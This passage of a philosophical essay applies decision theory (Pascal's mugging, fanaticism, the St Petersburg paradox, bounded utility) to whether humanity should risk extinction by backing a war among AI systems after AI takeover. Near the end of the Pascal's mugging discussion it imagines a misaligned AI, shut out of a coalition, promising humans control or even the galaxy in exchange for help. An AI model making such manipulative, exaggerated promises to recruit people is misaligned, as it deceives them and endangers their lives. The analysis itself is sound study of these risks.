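*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with more. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times the money, and a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times, so he keeps his wallet. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can now expect 100 happy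 days in return for one. He sets no limit on the value of happy days and isn't averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger's argument depends on Pascal agreeing to assign the same probability to every promise. While Pascal trusted larger promises less, the mugger could not persuade him. Once the probability is fixed, the mugger can promise a payoff large enough to outweigh it. Pascal could have refused to fix it, but Yudkowsky's version shows how hard it is to justify a rule that always lowers trust fast enough to offset larger promises.

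### Bets on the whole future

Tarsney describes the closest published case to the choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order. One option guarantees a very good future for all sentient life on Earth, with large populations enjoying prosperity, justice and happiness for hundreds of millions of years. The other gives a one in 10^100 chance of an even better future, and otherwise everyone dies at once. Tarsney expects most people to prefer the guarantee, however wonderful the better future would be.

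AI conflict is a similar gamble, but two differences make it look less mad. Tarsney's safe option is a flourishing world, while the unified order in the example offers only a 75% chance of survival without control. One in a million is also 10^94 times as likely as one in a googol. Someone could refuse Tarsney's gamble however large the prize and still think a one-in-a-million chance of a great enough recovery is worth the risk. The googol case is therefore good evidence against fanaticism, but much weaker evidence against preferring AI conflict at these odds.

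Goodsell (2023) uses a similar example in *Unbounded Utility* while defending the other side. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some outcome is important enough to justify giving up humanity's certain flourishing for that chance of achieving it, even though an asteroid will wipe everyone out if the gamble fails. Goodsell grants that it isn't obvious such outcomes exist, and that the idea may even seem implausible, but argues that they do.

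In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried a bet of this kind. With probability 51%, a second Earth appears somewhere else, and with probability 49%, everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried, who had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, accepted the hypothetical with two caveats. He wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

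After n rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51^n, and the number of Earths in that case is 2^n. The expected number of Earths is therefore 1.02^n.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths in that case | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | About 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 in 700,000 | About a million | 1.49 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10^30 | About 10^30 | 7.24 |

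The chance of winning any single round isn't small, so someone can refuse to play even once without taking a view on fanaticism. They may just think that a 2% expected gain doesn't justify a 49% risk of losing everything. But after 20 of these slightly favourable bets, the chance of winning is about as low as the chance of recovery in the example of AI conflict. The devil's trades also lead to a tiny chance of winning, but each trade offers much better terms.

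Bankman-Fried's answer is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because there is always some chance of a vast number of Earths. It is wrong for a player who never stops. That player has zero chance of surviving every round and so is certain to end up with nothing, even though each extra round raises the expected value. Someone who compares whole plans would therefore decide to stop eventually, but no stopping point maximizes expected value, because one more round would always increase it.

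Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding customers of his exchange, FTX (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). In March 2024, Judge Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin for the continued existence of life on earth, a remark that Cowen presented alongside the 2022 conversation (2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). The fraud is no evidence against expected value theory, which doesn't prescribe theft. The judge's complaint that the money wasn't Bankman-Fried's to use is more relevant to AI conflict, because whoever chose the war would be risking other people's lives.

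### How far to trust these reactions

Fanatics can reply that people's reactions to such cases are unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas note that nobody can grasp payoffs that grow without limit. They add that people have good reasons to hesitate in real situations with very high stakes and tiny probabilities, because the evidence may be bad, someone may be lying, or they may be hallucinating. These worries could affect people's judgement even when a philosopher stipulates that they don't apply. The online essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* objects more generally to choosing a decision theory by starting from verdicts such as "Obviously I shouldn't pay in Pascal's mugging".

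In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) answers that people accept principles partly because they fit judgements about cases, and that simplicity can't have infinite weight against those judgements. Birnbaum compares building a theory to fitting a curve, where a straight line should bend if it misses an important enough point. In practice this means maximising expected value except in cases like Pascal's mugging.

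This is a reasonable way to think about theories, but it doesn't help much with AI conflict. Birnbaum concedes that the proposal leaves open where the exception starts, and a commenter on the essay complained that it has no worked example in which curve-fitting changes a decision. Birnbaum also thinks a gamble counts as Pascalian only if its odds are drastically lower than those involved in wearing a seatbelt. People who disagree about AI conflict would be arguing over whether one in a million is low enough.

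The fanatic's reply has a weakness here too. Beckstead and Thomas's reasons for hesitating are distractions in a thought experiment that fixes all the probabilities, but they are relevant to a real decision about AI conflict, where somebody has to estimate the chance of recovery and could easily get it wrong. That risk of error could make someone reluctant to start a war even if they can imagine large numbers.

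### A gamble better than all its prizes

A more formal objection to fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. The standard game works like Russell's lottery W: it pays $2^n if a fair coin first lands heads on flip n. The expected winnings are

½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. It seems to follow that a person should pay any finite price to play, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, there is a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

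Bernoulli's contemporaries replied that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. This reply works for dollars but is less convincing when the prizes are good lives or centuries of human freedom. The encyclopedia quotes the economist Robert Aumann's remark that the payoffs might be religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences instead of goods one can buy. Stating the prizes in units of utility is enough to restore the paradox.

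Beckstead and Thomas show that a version of the problem arises for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values. Start with disempowered survival, worth d. By recklessness, some recovery is good enough that a half chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than certain disempowered survival. Call that recovery x₁. Again by recklessness, a quarter chance of some greater recovery, x₂, is better than x₁ for certain, an eighth chance of some x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on without end. The generalised St Petersburg gamble gives x₁ if the first head comes on the first flip, x₂ if it comes on the second, and xₙ if it comes on the nth. For someone who ranks prospects by expected value, the prizes would have to grow like this:

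| First head on flip | Probability | Prize worth slightly more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2d |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8d |
| 3 | 1/8 | 64d |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,024d |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^(n(n+1)/2) × d |

The gamble is better than x₃, one of its own prizes. It includes a 1/16 chance of x₄ and gives something better than extinction in every other case, so it is at least as good as a 1/16 chance of x₄ with extinction otherwise. By construction, that is better than getting x₃ for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than anything it could yield.

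That breaks a principle Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, then it is the better prospect. Since the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, the principle implies that it is better than itself. A fanatic could avoid this result by rejecting the assumption that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. But that assumption is even harder to give up. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a serious objection to recklessness, because the timid theories they consider don't have the problem.

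The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The problem still arises if the chance of payment falls slowly enough as the prizes grow, and Jeffrey gave no reason to think it falls faster. The same could be true of recovery. If recovered humans had a half chance of building a civilisation worth 2d, a quarter chance of one worth 4d, and so on, the expected value of recovery would be infinite even though every possible civilisation had finite value. There would be no single V to put into the break-even inequality.

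Goodsell therefore develops a decision theory for unbounded utility and shows that it is consistent. The theory keeps most of the orthodox principles but allows a gamble to be better than every one of its outcomes. This is a good answer to the charge that fanaticism is incoherent. The theory is still strange, though, and Goodsell describes taking the St Petersburg gamble as leading to certain disappointment.

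The paradox has limited bearing on AI conflict as set up here, with three possible outcomes and a fixed V. It undermines fanaticism as a general principle, and with it the claim that some finite V must be large enough to justify the gamble. But if V really is that large, and expected value is a good guide in ordinary, finite cases, the paradox gives no reason to reject the gamble.

### Infinity obsession

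Fanaticism as defined here concerns finite payoffs, but Beckstead and Thomas show that it also commits people to chasing infinite ones. Compare three prospects:

- A gives an infinitely good outcome with probability p, and nothing otherwise.
- B gives a finite payoff y with the same probability p, and nothing otherwise.
- C gives a finite payoff x for certain.

Recklessness implies that for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. An infinite payoff is better than y, so a chance p of an infinite payoff is at least as good as the same chance of y. By transitivity, it is also better than x for certain. A fanatic must therefore accept infinity obsession, which means preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain.

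Eventwise dominance, the principle about supposing a proposition true and then false, strengthens the result. Suppose conflict has a higher chance of an infinitely good outcome than the unified order, and would produce one in every case where the unified order would. In those cases the two are equally good. In all the others, only conflict has any chance of an infinitely good outcome, so it is better however good the unified order's finite outcomes are. Conflict is therefore better overall. If the unified order had the higher chance, the same argument would favour it.

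If no outcome is infinitely bad, and extinction is the worst that can happen, an infinity-obsessed person would choose between the two worlds solely by which has the higher chance of an infinite payoff. If that chance were one in 10^40 under the unified order and two in 10^40 under conflict, they would prefer conflict even if it almost always killed everyone and had no chance of any finite recovery. With the figures reversed, they would prefer the unified order even if conflict would otherwise guarantee a magnificent finite recovery. The added extinction risk, the added recovery chance and the ratio of V to d would matter only if the chances of an infinite payoff were exactly equal.

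Nobody knows whether recovered humans or a stable AI order would have the higher chance of producing infinite happiness. Recovered humans might look for a way to create infinitely many happy lives. But a stable AI order would have more time and better technology, and might keep humans happy forever as a side effect of something else. Even Bankman-Fried told Cowen that, as far as he knew, nobody who thought about infinite utility had felt good about the conclusions they reached.

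Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps our descendants survive and flourish is probably also the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible. This would limit the damage, because the finite and infinite calculations may then lead to the same choices. Bostrom calls this kind of claim an empirical stabilising assumption. It is plausible for preventing pandemics but fails for AI conflict, because human survival is more likely in one world, while only the other offers a chance of humans flourishing on their own terms.

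The assumption also gives fanatics strange reasons for sensible choices. Their main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give them infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor reason. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a far-future society that is nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and is right. If that society were obsessed with infinite value, it would still put nearly all its resources into looking for an infinite payoff instead of building a utopia.

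Ignoring infinite payoffs wouldn't fully solve the problem. Every prize in a generalised St Petersburg gamble is finite, yet Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics who accept eventwise dominance must also prefer any chance of facing such a gamble to any guaranteed finite payoff.

### A mugging or an ordinary long shot?

Perhaps a fanatic can refuse to pay muggers and still accept other long shots. Kaczmarek defends this view with a rule that lets people ignore outlandish possibilities. An outcome is outlandish if it could happen only under models of the world that a person barely believes. The shifty man's spell is both improbable and outlandish, whereas a coin landing heads ten times in a row is improbable but fits what people already think about coins.

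Kaczmarek first considers a simpler rule, which lets people ignore any possibility that would require a large enough change to their model of the world. This rule fails when people are unsure which model is right. Suppose a device built in a garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and its owner thinks each theory equally likely. The disaster is very far-fetched on the rival theory, but telling the owner to ignore it would be terrible advice. The final rule therefore lets people ignore an outcome only if their combined credence in all the models that allow it is very low.

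Human recovery after a war among AI systems passes this test if people give reasonable credence to models in which the machines cripple each other and some humans survive. The size of the payoff must also pass. A mugger who keeps raising the offer must eventually claim something that contradicts what people believe about the world, and Kaczmarek's rule then lets the fanatic ignore the offer. A fanatic could count a recovered civilisation that spreads through nearby galaxies, if that seems physically realistic, but could ignore one that needs unknown physics to become 10^4,000 times as valuable as disempowered survival. The rule therefore answers one objection to the AI gamble, but it also excludes the limitless payoffs that could justify the gamble at any odds.

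The rule permits but doesn't require people to ignore outlandish outcomes, and Kaczmarek leans towards allowing them to gamble on magic. It also leaves open what to do about gambles that involve only realistic possibilities. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, appealing not to magic but to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects the fate of humanity. If this still seems like a mugging, then showing that human recovery is physically possible isn't enough to show that the AI gamble avoids the same mistake.

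Tarsney (2018) offers another way to separate the cases in *Exceeding Expectations*, arguing that if people are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, stochastic dominance alone supports most of the plausible verdicts of expected value theory while avoiding most of its pitfalls in cases like Pascal's mugging. On this approach, the verdict depends on how large the probability is relative to the background uncertainty, not on how far-fetched the story sounds. If our uncertainty is as wide as Tarsney suggests, we might have to accept the gamble on AI conflict at one in a million but not a mugger's offer at one in 10 quadrillion.

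The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on long-shot causes with voting, which most people don't regard as Pascalian even though one vote rarely changes the result. The comparison applies better to attempts to prevent extinction than to the AI gamble. Voting takes an hour or so, while AI conflict in the example lowers humanity's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Pascal also lost little, only the livres equivalent to one happy day. Someone could therefore deny that the AI gamble is a Pascalian mugging and still consider it much worse than what happened to Pascal.

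Another difference is that the mugging depends on a stranger's offer. Early commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the stranger has an obvious motive to lie, and that anyone known to pay such people would soon meet more of them. These are good reasons to refuse a mugger, but they don't apply to a long shot that nobody is offering.

An offer of recovery might well come from a misaligned AI system. For example, a system that the others have shut out of a stable coalition could ask humans to help it break up the coalition, and promise to give them back control of the world if it wins. If they doubted its word, it could promise them the galaxy as well. This would be very close to Bostrom's dialogue, with a mugger who may be far cleverer than Pascal and has every reason to exaggerate. When humans estimate the chance of recovery, they should ignore the size of the promise or treat a bigger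 promise as a reason for more suspicion.

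## Bounded utility and the limit on what recovery can count for

An AI system that wants human help in a war can always promise humans a bigger future, but bigger promises eventually make almost no difference to people whose utility is bounded. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) calls utility bounded if there is some number M such that the utility of every outcome lies between −M and M. There need not be a best outcome, since utility can keep rising from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on without ever reaching 1.

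A ceiling on how much recovery can count for doesn't by itself prevent a one-in-a-million chance of recovery from justifying a large extra risk of extinction. Whether it can depends on how far below the ceiling disempowered survival lies.

### Why decision theorists accept a ceiling

Expected utility theory rests on axioms about rational preference. One of them, continuity, implies that a small enough chance of recovery, with extinction otherwise, is worse than certain disempowered survival. The same must hold for any other prize better than disempowered survival. If utility had no upper bound, someone could construct a gamble, like the St Petersburg game, whose prizes grow so fast that its expected utility is infinite. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it would have infinite expected utility, so no chance would be small enough to be worse than certain disempowered survival, and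 continuity would fail. As Kosonen points out, the standard versions of the axioms therefore require bounded utility.

People who reject the ceiling can also lose money for nothing. In an example Kosonen takes from Russell and Isaacs, someone holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes are happy lives. Once they know their prize, they will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh gamble with slightly smaller prizes, because the fresh gamble is better than any finite prize. They can foresee this, so they pay $50 in advance to keep their ticket and hear no more offers, even though they could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

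Russell gives a related argument about the value of information. In the pair of gambles that undermined the Indus Valley argument, the second had slightly larger prizes. Someone could choose the second immediately, or first find out which prize it would give and then choose whichever gamble looks better. No finite prize looks as good as the first gamble, so someone who finds out first will always choose the first gamble, which is the worse of the two. The information has made their plan worse, which should never happen. The principle behind this argument, together with other standard axioms, leads to expected utility with a ceiling.

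These are good arguments, but they all rely on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order has only three. They also don't show how high the ceiling on utility is. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal a biased coin toss. If it lands heads, a thousand googolplex happy planets will come into existence. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, but Pascal, whose utility is unbounded, accepts because the prize is so large. Kosonen notes that bounded utility would have the same result if the ceiling were high enough and the floor low enough.

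### Limits on value and limits on risk

Beckstead and Thomas distinguish two explanations for a ceiling on utility. The first is that value itself may be bounded, so that beyond some point another billion happy lives make the world hardly any better. A flourishing galaxy might then be scarcely better than a flourishing planet. The second is that value may have no limit, but people should be so averse to risk that each extra unit of value adds much less utility than the last. In that case, the galaxy might be a billion times better than the planet and still not justify much extra risk.

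It is hard to believe that the value of people's lives is bounded, because the billionth person to regain their freedom benefits as much as the first. Bounded utility avoids this problem, but it requires very strong risk aversion, because milder kinds leave utility without an upper limit. For example, the utility function log(1 + x/d), where x is the value of an outcome, is risk averse but still rises without limit. Under this function, a valuable enough recovery would justify accepting 50 percentage points of extra extinction risk for a one-in-a-million chance of achieving it. That recovery would have to be worth about 10^150,515 times as much as disempowered survival. Someone with this function is therefore a fanatic in theory but would refuse the gamble for any recovery that seems physically possible.

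The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion transforms probabilities rather than utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that it still leads to recklessness unless utility has a ceiling. Suppose people square the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of recovery then gets a weight of one in a trillion. In the stipulated example, where conflict cuts humanity's chance of survival from 75% to 25%, the break-even value of V rises from about 500,000 times d to about 500 billion times d. This is much more cautious, but a large enough recovery would still justify the higher extinction risk.

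### The break-even ratio under a ceiling

Give extinction a utility of 0, and let B be the ceiling. Write u(d) for the utility of disempowered survival and u(V) for that of recovery. By the same reasoning as before, conflict has the higher expected utility exactly when

Δr(u(V) − u(d)) > Δe·u(d).

However good recovery is, u(V) can't exceed B. So the left side can't exceed Δr(B − u(d)), and if conflict adds any extinction risk at all, it can win only if

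**Δr/Δe > u(d)/(B − u(d)).**

The right side compares what humanity would lose through extinction with the most it could gain through recovery. If the ceiling is 1 and conflict adds 50 percentage points of extinction risk, the condition works out like this:

| Utility of disempowered survival | Added recovery chance must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 |
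| One in a million | 5 in 10 million |

The first row rules out conflict entirely. If conflict adds 50 points of extinction risk, it can't also add more than 50 points of recovery chance, because the probabilities would sum to more than one. The limit is tighter in the stipulated example, where a 75% risk of extinction leaves at most a 25% chance of recovery. Anyone who values disempowered survival at a third of the ceiling or more should refuse such a war even if every survivor would regain control.

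In the last row, the ceiling gives little protection. A one-in-a-million chance of recovery is enough to justify the gamble if recovery has a utility just over half the ceiling. The gamble is worth considering at those odds only if disempowered survival has a utility below about two millionths of the ceiling. Someone who values disempowered survival at a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling should still refuse, however good recovery would be.

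A bound blocks the gamble only if disempowered survival sits well above extinction on the utility scale. That depends partly on how good life under AI rule would be, and partly on how quickly utility levels off. Take the function u(x) = x/(x + k), which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it when x equals k. If d is the value of disempowered survival, the gamble is worth taking when the added recovery chance exceeds d/k times the added extinction risk. That multiple is 1 if k equals d, but only one millionth if k is a million times d. Nothing in the axioms favours one value of k over another, so two people who both accept bounded utility can disagree about the war as sharply as a fanatic and a critic of fanaticism.

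### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses bounded utility to work out how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the extra consumption outweighs the risk of losing everything. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person, and this ratio rises as people get richer. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

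If utility is logarithmic, and so has no ceiling, the society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches about 33%. When Jones uses a standard bounded function, in which the value of life rises faster, the society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With a still more sharply curved function, it accepts a total risk of only 2%. If the AI's annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society shouldn't run the AI at all under any of the three functions.

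A second version of the model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth instead of the usual 2%, for infinite consumption straight away, and for 10% growth with half the usual death rate. The parameter γ measures how sharply utility levels off.

| Utility function | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
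|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

All three of these functions have a ceiling, but its height differs. On a scale where death is 0 and life in the United States today is 6, the ceiling is 7 when γ is 2, so infinite wealth can add only one unit. When γ is 1.01, the ceiling is 106, and a person with this bounded function would accept a 93% risk of extinction for infinite consumption.

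The bounded break-even ratio gives nearly the same answers. If life today is the safe option, with a utility of 6, and infinite consumption is the prize, with a utility of 7, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%. Jones's figure is half that because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway, so they have less to gain from AI.

Jones (2025) argues in a set of slides that people don't need a fourth flat-screen TV but do need more years to enjoy what they have, so they should pay a lot to stay alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk makes sense even if future generations count for nothing.

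A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the main result is almost built in, since people who don't care much about enormously wonderful futures won't risk much to reach them. This is partly fair, but the ceiling in Jones's model is plausible because it applies to what each person consumes, and people get less out of a third phone than a first. The model also starts from a comfortable modern life, which is close to the ceiling when γ is 2 or 3, while disempowered survival may be far below it.

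Recovery also has value that this ceiling doesn't limit. It could mean more people, longer lives and a civilisation that lasts for millions of years, and in Jones's model total welfare rises in proportion to the number of people. When Jones gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption rises to about 91%, even when γ is 2 or 3. If AI made the population grow almost as fast as the model discounts the future, total welfare would become almost unlimited and the acceptable risk would approach 100%. To limit how much a recovered civilisation can count for, the bound has to apply to the total value of the world, and a bound of that kind is much harder to defend.

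### Caution in the wrong place

Beckstead and Thomas object that bounded theories are absurdly cautious near the ceiling. In their example, one coin toss gives someone 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years comes close enough to the ceiling, the first toss is better on a bounded theory, because the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happy life add less value than the extra second of misery removes. Kosonen makes the same point with an example in which a vast number of additional happy lives can't make up for an equally likely headache.

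Extreme caution seems more reasonable when the risk is extinction. With u(x) = x/(x + k), a civilisation worth a million times k has a utility of about 0.999999, so its people should refuse a two-in-a-million risk of extinction even to make their civilisation a trillion times more valuable. Many readers would call that prudent, and it is less strange than caring more about a headache than about billions of lives.

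This caution discourages gambles by people who already have nearly everything, but disempowered survivors of an AI conflict may have very little. For outcomes worth much less than k, the function is almost a straight line, so maximizing bounded utility is almost the same as maximizing expected value. If disempowered survival is worth a millionth of k, someone with this function would trade it for a 1% chance of something just over 100 times as good and a 99% chance of extinction. The bound starts to make them more cautious only when the prize approaches k.

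A bound on total value can also go against everyone's interests. Kosonen shows that combining it with total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, leads people to choose some prospects that are worse for certain individuals and better for nobody. For example, suppose a unified AI order guarantees everyone alive a life worth 1, while conflict gives equal chances that everyone gets a life worth 3 or that everyone dies. If we ignore future generations and assume that a prospect is as good for a person as their expected welfare, conflict is better for everyone, because it gives each person an expected welfare of 1.5. But if k equals the number of people, the unified order has a utility of 0.5 and conflict has an expected utility of only 0.375.

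A defender of the bound might accept this. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying, but acknowledges that many people instinctively see the two as different. The bounded function fits that instinct. With k equal to the population and each life worth 1, losing a tenth of the people for certain gives a utility of about 0.474, whereas a 10% chance of losing everyone gives an expected utility of 0.45. If extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, then a good theory should sometimes depart from what is best for each person taken separately.

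### Flourishing in remote galaxies

The case for an AI war also depends on how much value there is in other galaxies, which is harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if value is bounded and enough good things happened in remote places long ago, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would achieve almost nothing. With u(x) = x/(x + k), this effect strengthens the case for AI conflict, even though it makes recovery count for less.

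Suppose that the rest of the universe certainly contains value w, whatever happens to humans. The total value of the universe is then w if humans go extinct, w + d if they survive under AI rule, and w + V if they recover. The utility that extinction would destroy is

u(w + d) − u(w) = dk / ((w + k)(w + d + k)).

The most that recovery could add to disempowered survival is

1 − u(w + d) = k / (w + d + k).

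Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio that Δr/Δe must exceed:

**d/(w + k).**

The larger w is, the smaller this ratio. A rich universe leaves less room for recovery to add utility, but it reduces the utility of disempowered survival even more. Suppose that k equals d and that conflict adds 50 percentage points of extinction risk:

| Value elsewhere in the universe | Added recovery chance must exceed |
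|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 99 times d | 0.005 |
| 999,999 times d | 5 in 10 million |

People who believed that humanity was alone would rightly refuse to start the war. If astronomers then found enough happy civilisations, too far away for us to reach them or for them to notice us, the same people could have a reason to start it at odds of one in a million.

Recovery would still have to be valuable enough. For a finite V, the required ratio is d(w + V + k)/((w + k)(V − d)). As w grows, this approaches d/(V − d), the original condition from expected value theory. If k equals d and recovery is worth a million times d, the gamble at one in a million becomes worthwhile once the remote civilisations are worth slightly more than a million times d. So if the universe contains enough value elsewhere, the bound no longer provides the caution it was supposed to.

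Other bounded functions avoid this problem. With u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k), adding a sure background value w multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor, exp(−w/k). The factor cancels, so the required ratio is exp(d/k) − 1 however many happy civilisations there are. Russell describes a function of this kind, −2^(−n) for n happy lives, to show that a bounded theory's rankings need not depend on a sure background.

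Russell points out that the function has no floor, so bad enough outcomes dominate every decision. It prevents fanaticism about good outcomes but leads to fanaticism about outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose a war among AI systems would almost certainly lead to the best future imaginable but had a one-in-a-million chance of mass suffering 14 times k below extinction. The war's expected utility would be about −0.2, so someone with this function would prefer certain extinction.

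Adding a floor on utility would make the background matter again. It would also mean that terrible outcomes eventually stop getting much worse, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible than a ceiling on how good outcomes can be. In Kosonen's example, a chance of one extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a huge number of additional miserable lives.

Even when all outcomes are good, the exponential function works only if what happens elsewhere is unrelated to what happens here, and the two could easily be correlated. If AI systems generally wreck each other in war, other civilisations that lost control to AI may also have recovered. Human recovery would then tend to happen in a universe that was already full of good things. If those cases had a background worth ten times k, and all the others had no background value, the added recovery chance would have to be about 22,000 times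 higher to justify the war. It seems wrong that humans should be less willing to fight for their freedom because other species would be free in the same circumstances.

### Lingering Doubt

Bounded theories can also favor long shots. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, the people of Utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived as well as they do, but their historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a horrible past. The Utopians can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are accurate, or one that benefits only a few people, and only if the records were faked. On a bounded view, the second option can be better. If the past was good, the world's total value is already so close to the upper bound that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing, whereas a horrible past leaves room for even a small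 benefit to matter.

The function u(x) = x/(x + k) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a good past is worth 999k and a bad one nothing. A small benefit then adds about a million times as much utility if the past was bad as if it was good. If the conspiracy theory has a one in 1,000 chance of being true and the second option does only a hundredth as much good as the first, the second option is still about ten times better.

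The same thing can happen in the choice about AI conflict. Suppose people are 99.9% sure that the rest of the universe contains a million times as much value as disempowered survival, and think there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is empty. Let k again equal d. If they were certain of the million, the added recovery chance would need to be only about a millionth of the added extinction risk to justify war. With a one in 1,000 chance that the rest of the universe is empty, it must be about 99.8% of that risk. The choice depends mostly on this improbable case because nearly all the utility at stake lies there.

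In this example, a remote possibility about distant galaxies determines the choice in favour of peace. That result will please critics of the gamble, but they adopted a ceiling to stop remote possibilities from determining important decisions. A ceiling also doesn't settle every case in which an action slightly shifts a middling probability, since Tarsney shows that bounded expected utility isn't generally anti-fanatical about these cases.

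### What defenders of the bound can say

Defenders of bounded utility can reply that everyone has to accept some strange dependence on remote events. Russell's proof shows that Stochastic Dominance rules out always ignoring the background, provided that enough good in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another. So a bounded theory's dependence on remote galaxies isn't enough on its own to refute it.

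This helps less than it might seem, because although Russell's proof needs infinite lotteries, the calculation with x/(x + k) needs only a fixed amount of happiness that nobody can affect. A fixed amount is independent of everything, so x/(x + k) violates even the restricted principle that Wilkinson uses to repair the Egyptology argument. Defenders could reject that principle too, but they would then have to explain why the existence of happy aliens is a reason to risk human extinction.

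A more promising reply is to give different parts of the universe their own utility ceilings. In one of Russell's models, total utility is the sum of a bounded utility for nearby events and another for distant ones. Remote galaxies then add the same amount to the expected utility of AI conflict and of a unified order, so they cancel out, even when events there are correlated with human recovery. If human civilisation stayed nearby, the break-even ratio would use only the nearby ceiling, and discoveries about aliens would never change the verdict on the war.

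The drawback is that once a distant galaxy is near the upper limit on its value, no improvement there could compensate for a great loss on Earth, even if the improvement helped vastly more people. Russell describes this as a region mysteriously running out of room for value. This is odd, but perhaps less odd than making whether humans should risk extinction depend on galaxies they can't reach.

Giving each region its own ceiling on utility becomes a problem when people can move between regions. Recovery is so valuable partly because free humans might settle other galaxies, and a civilisation near its ceiling at home could keep adding a great deal of utility by spreading into regions with ceilings of their own. If the number of regions were unlimited and each had the same ceiling, total utility would have no ceiling, and a large enough recovery would again justify the gamble at any odds. Russell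 mentions that the total could be kept finite by putting people in some order and giving each one exponentially less weight than the last. People further down the list in a recovered civilisation would then count for less and less, although each of them would value their freedom just as much.

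## Ignoring very small probabilities

People can refuse the gamble without capping utility by ignoring the chance of recovery when it is small enough, however valuable recovery would be. This approach, called probability discounting, is older than expected utility theory. In 1714, a year after introducing the St Petersburg paradox, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add greatly to the expectation.

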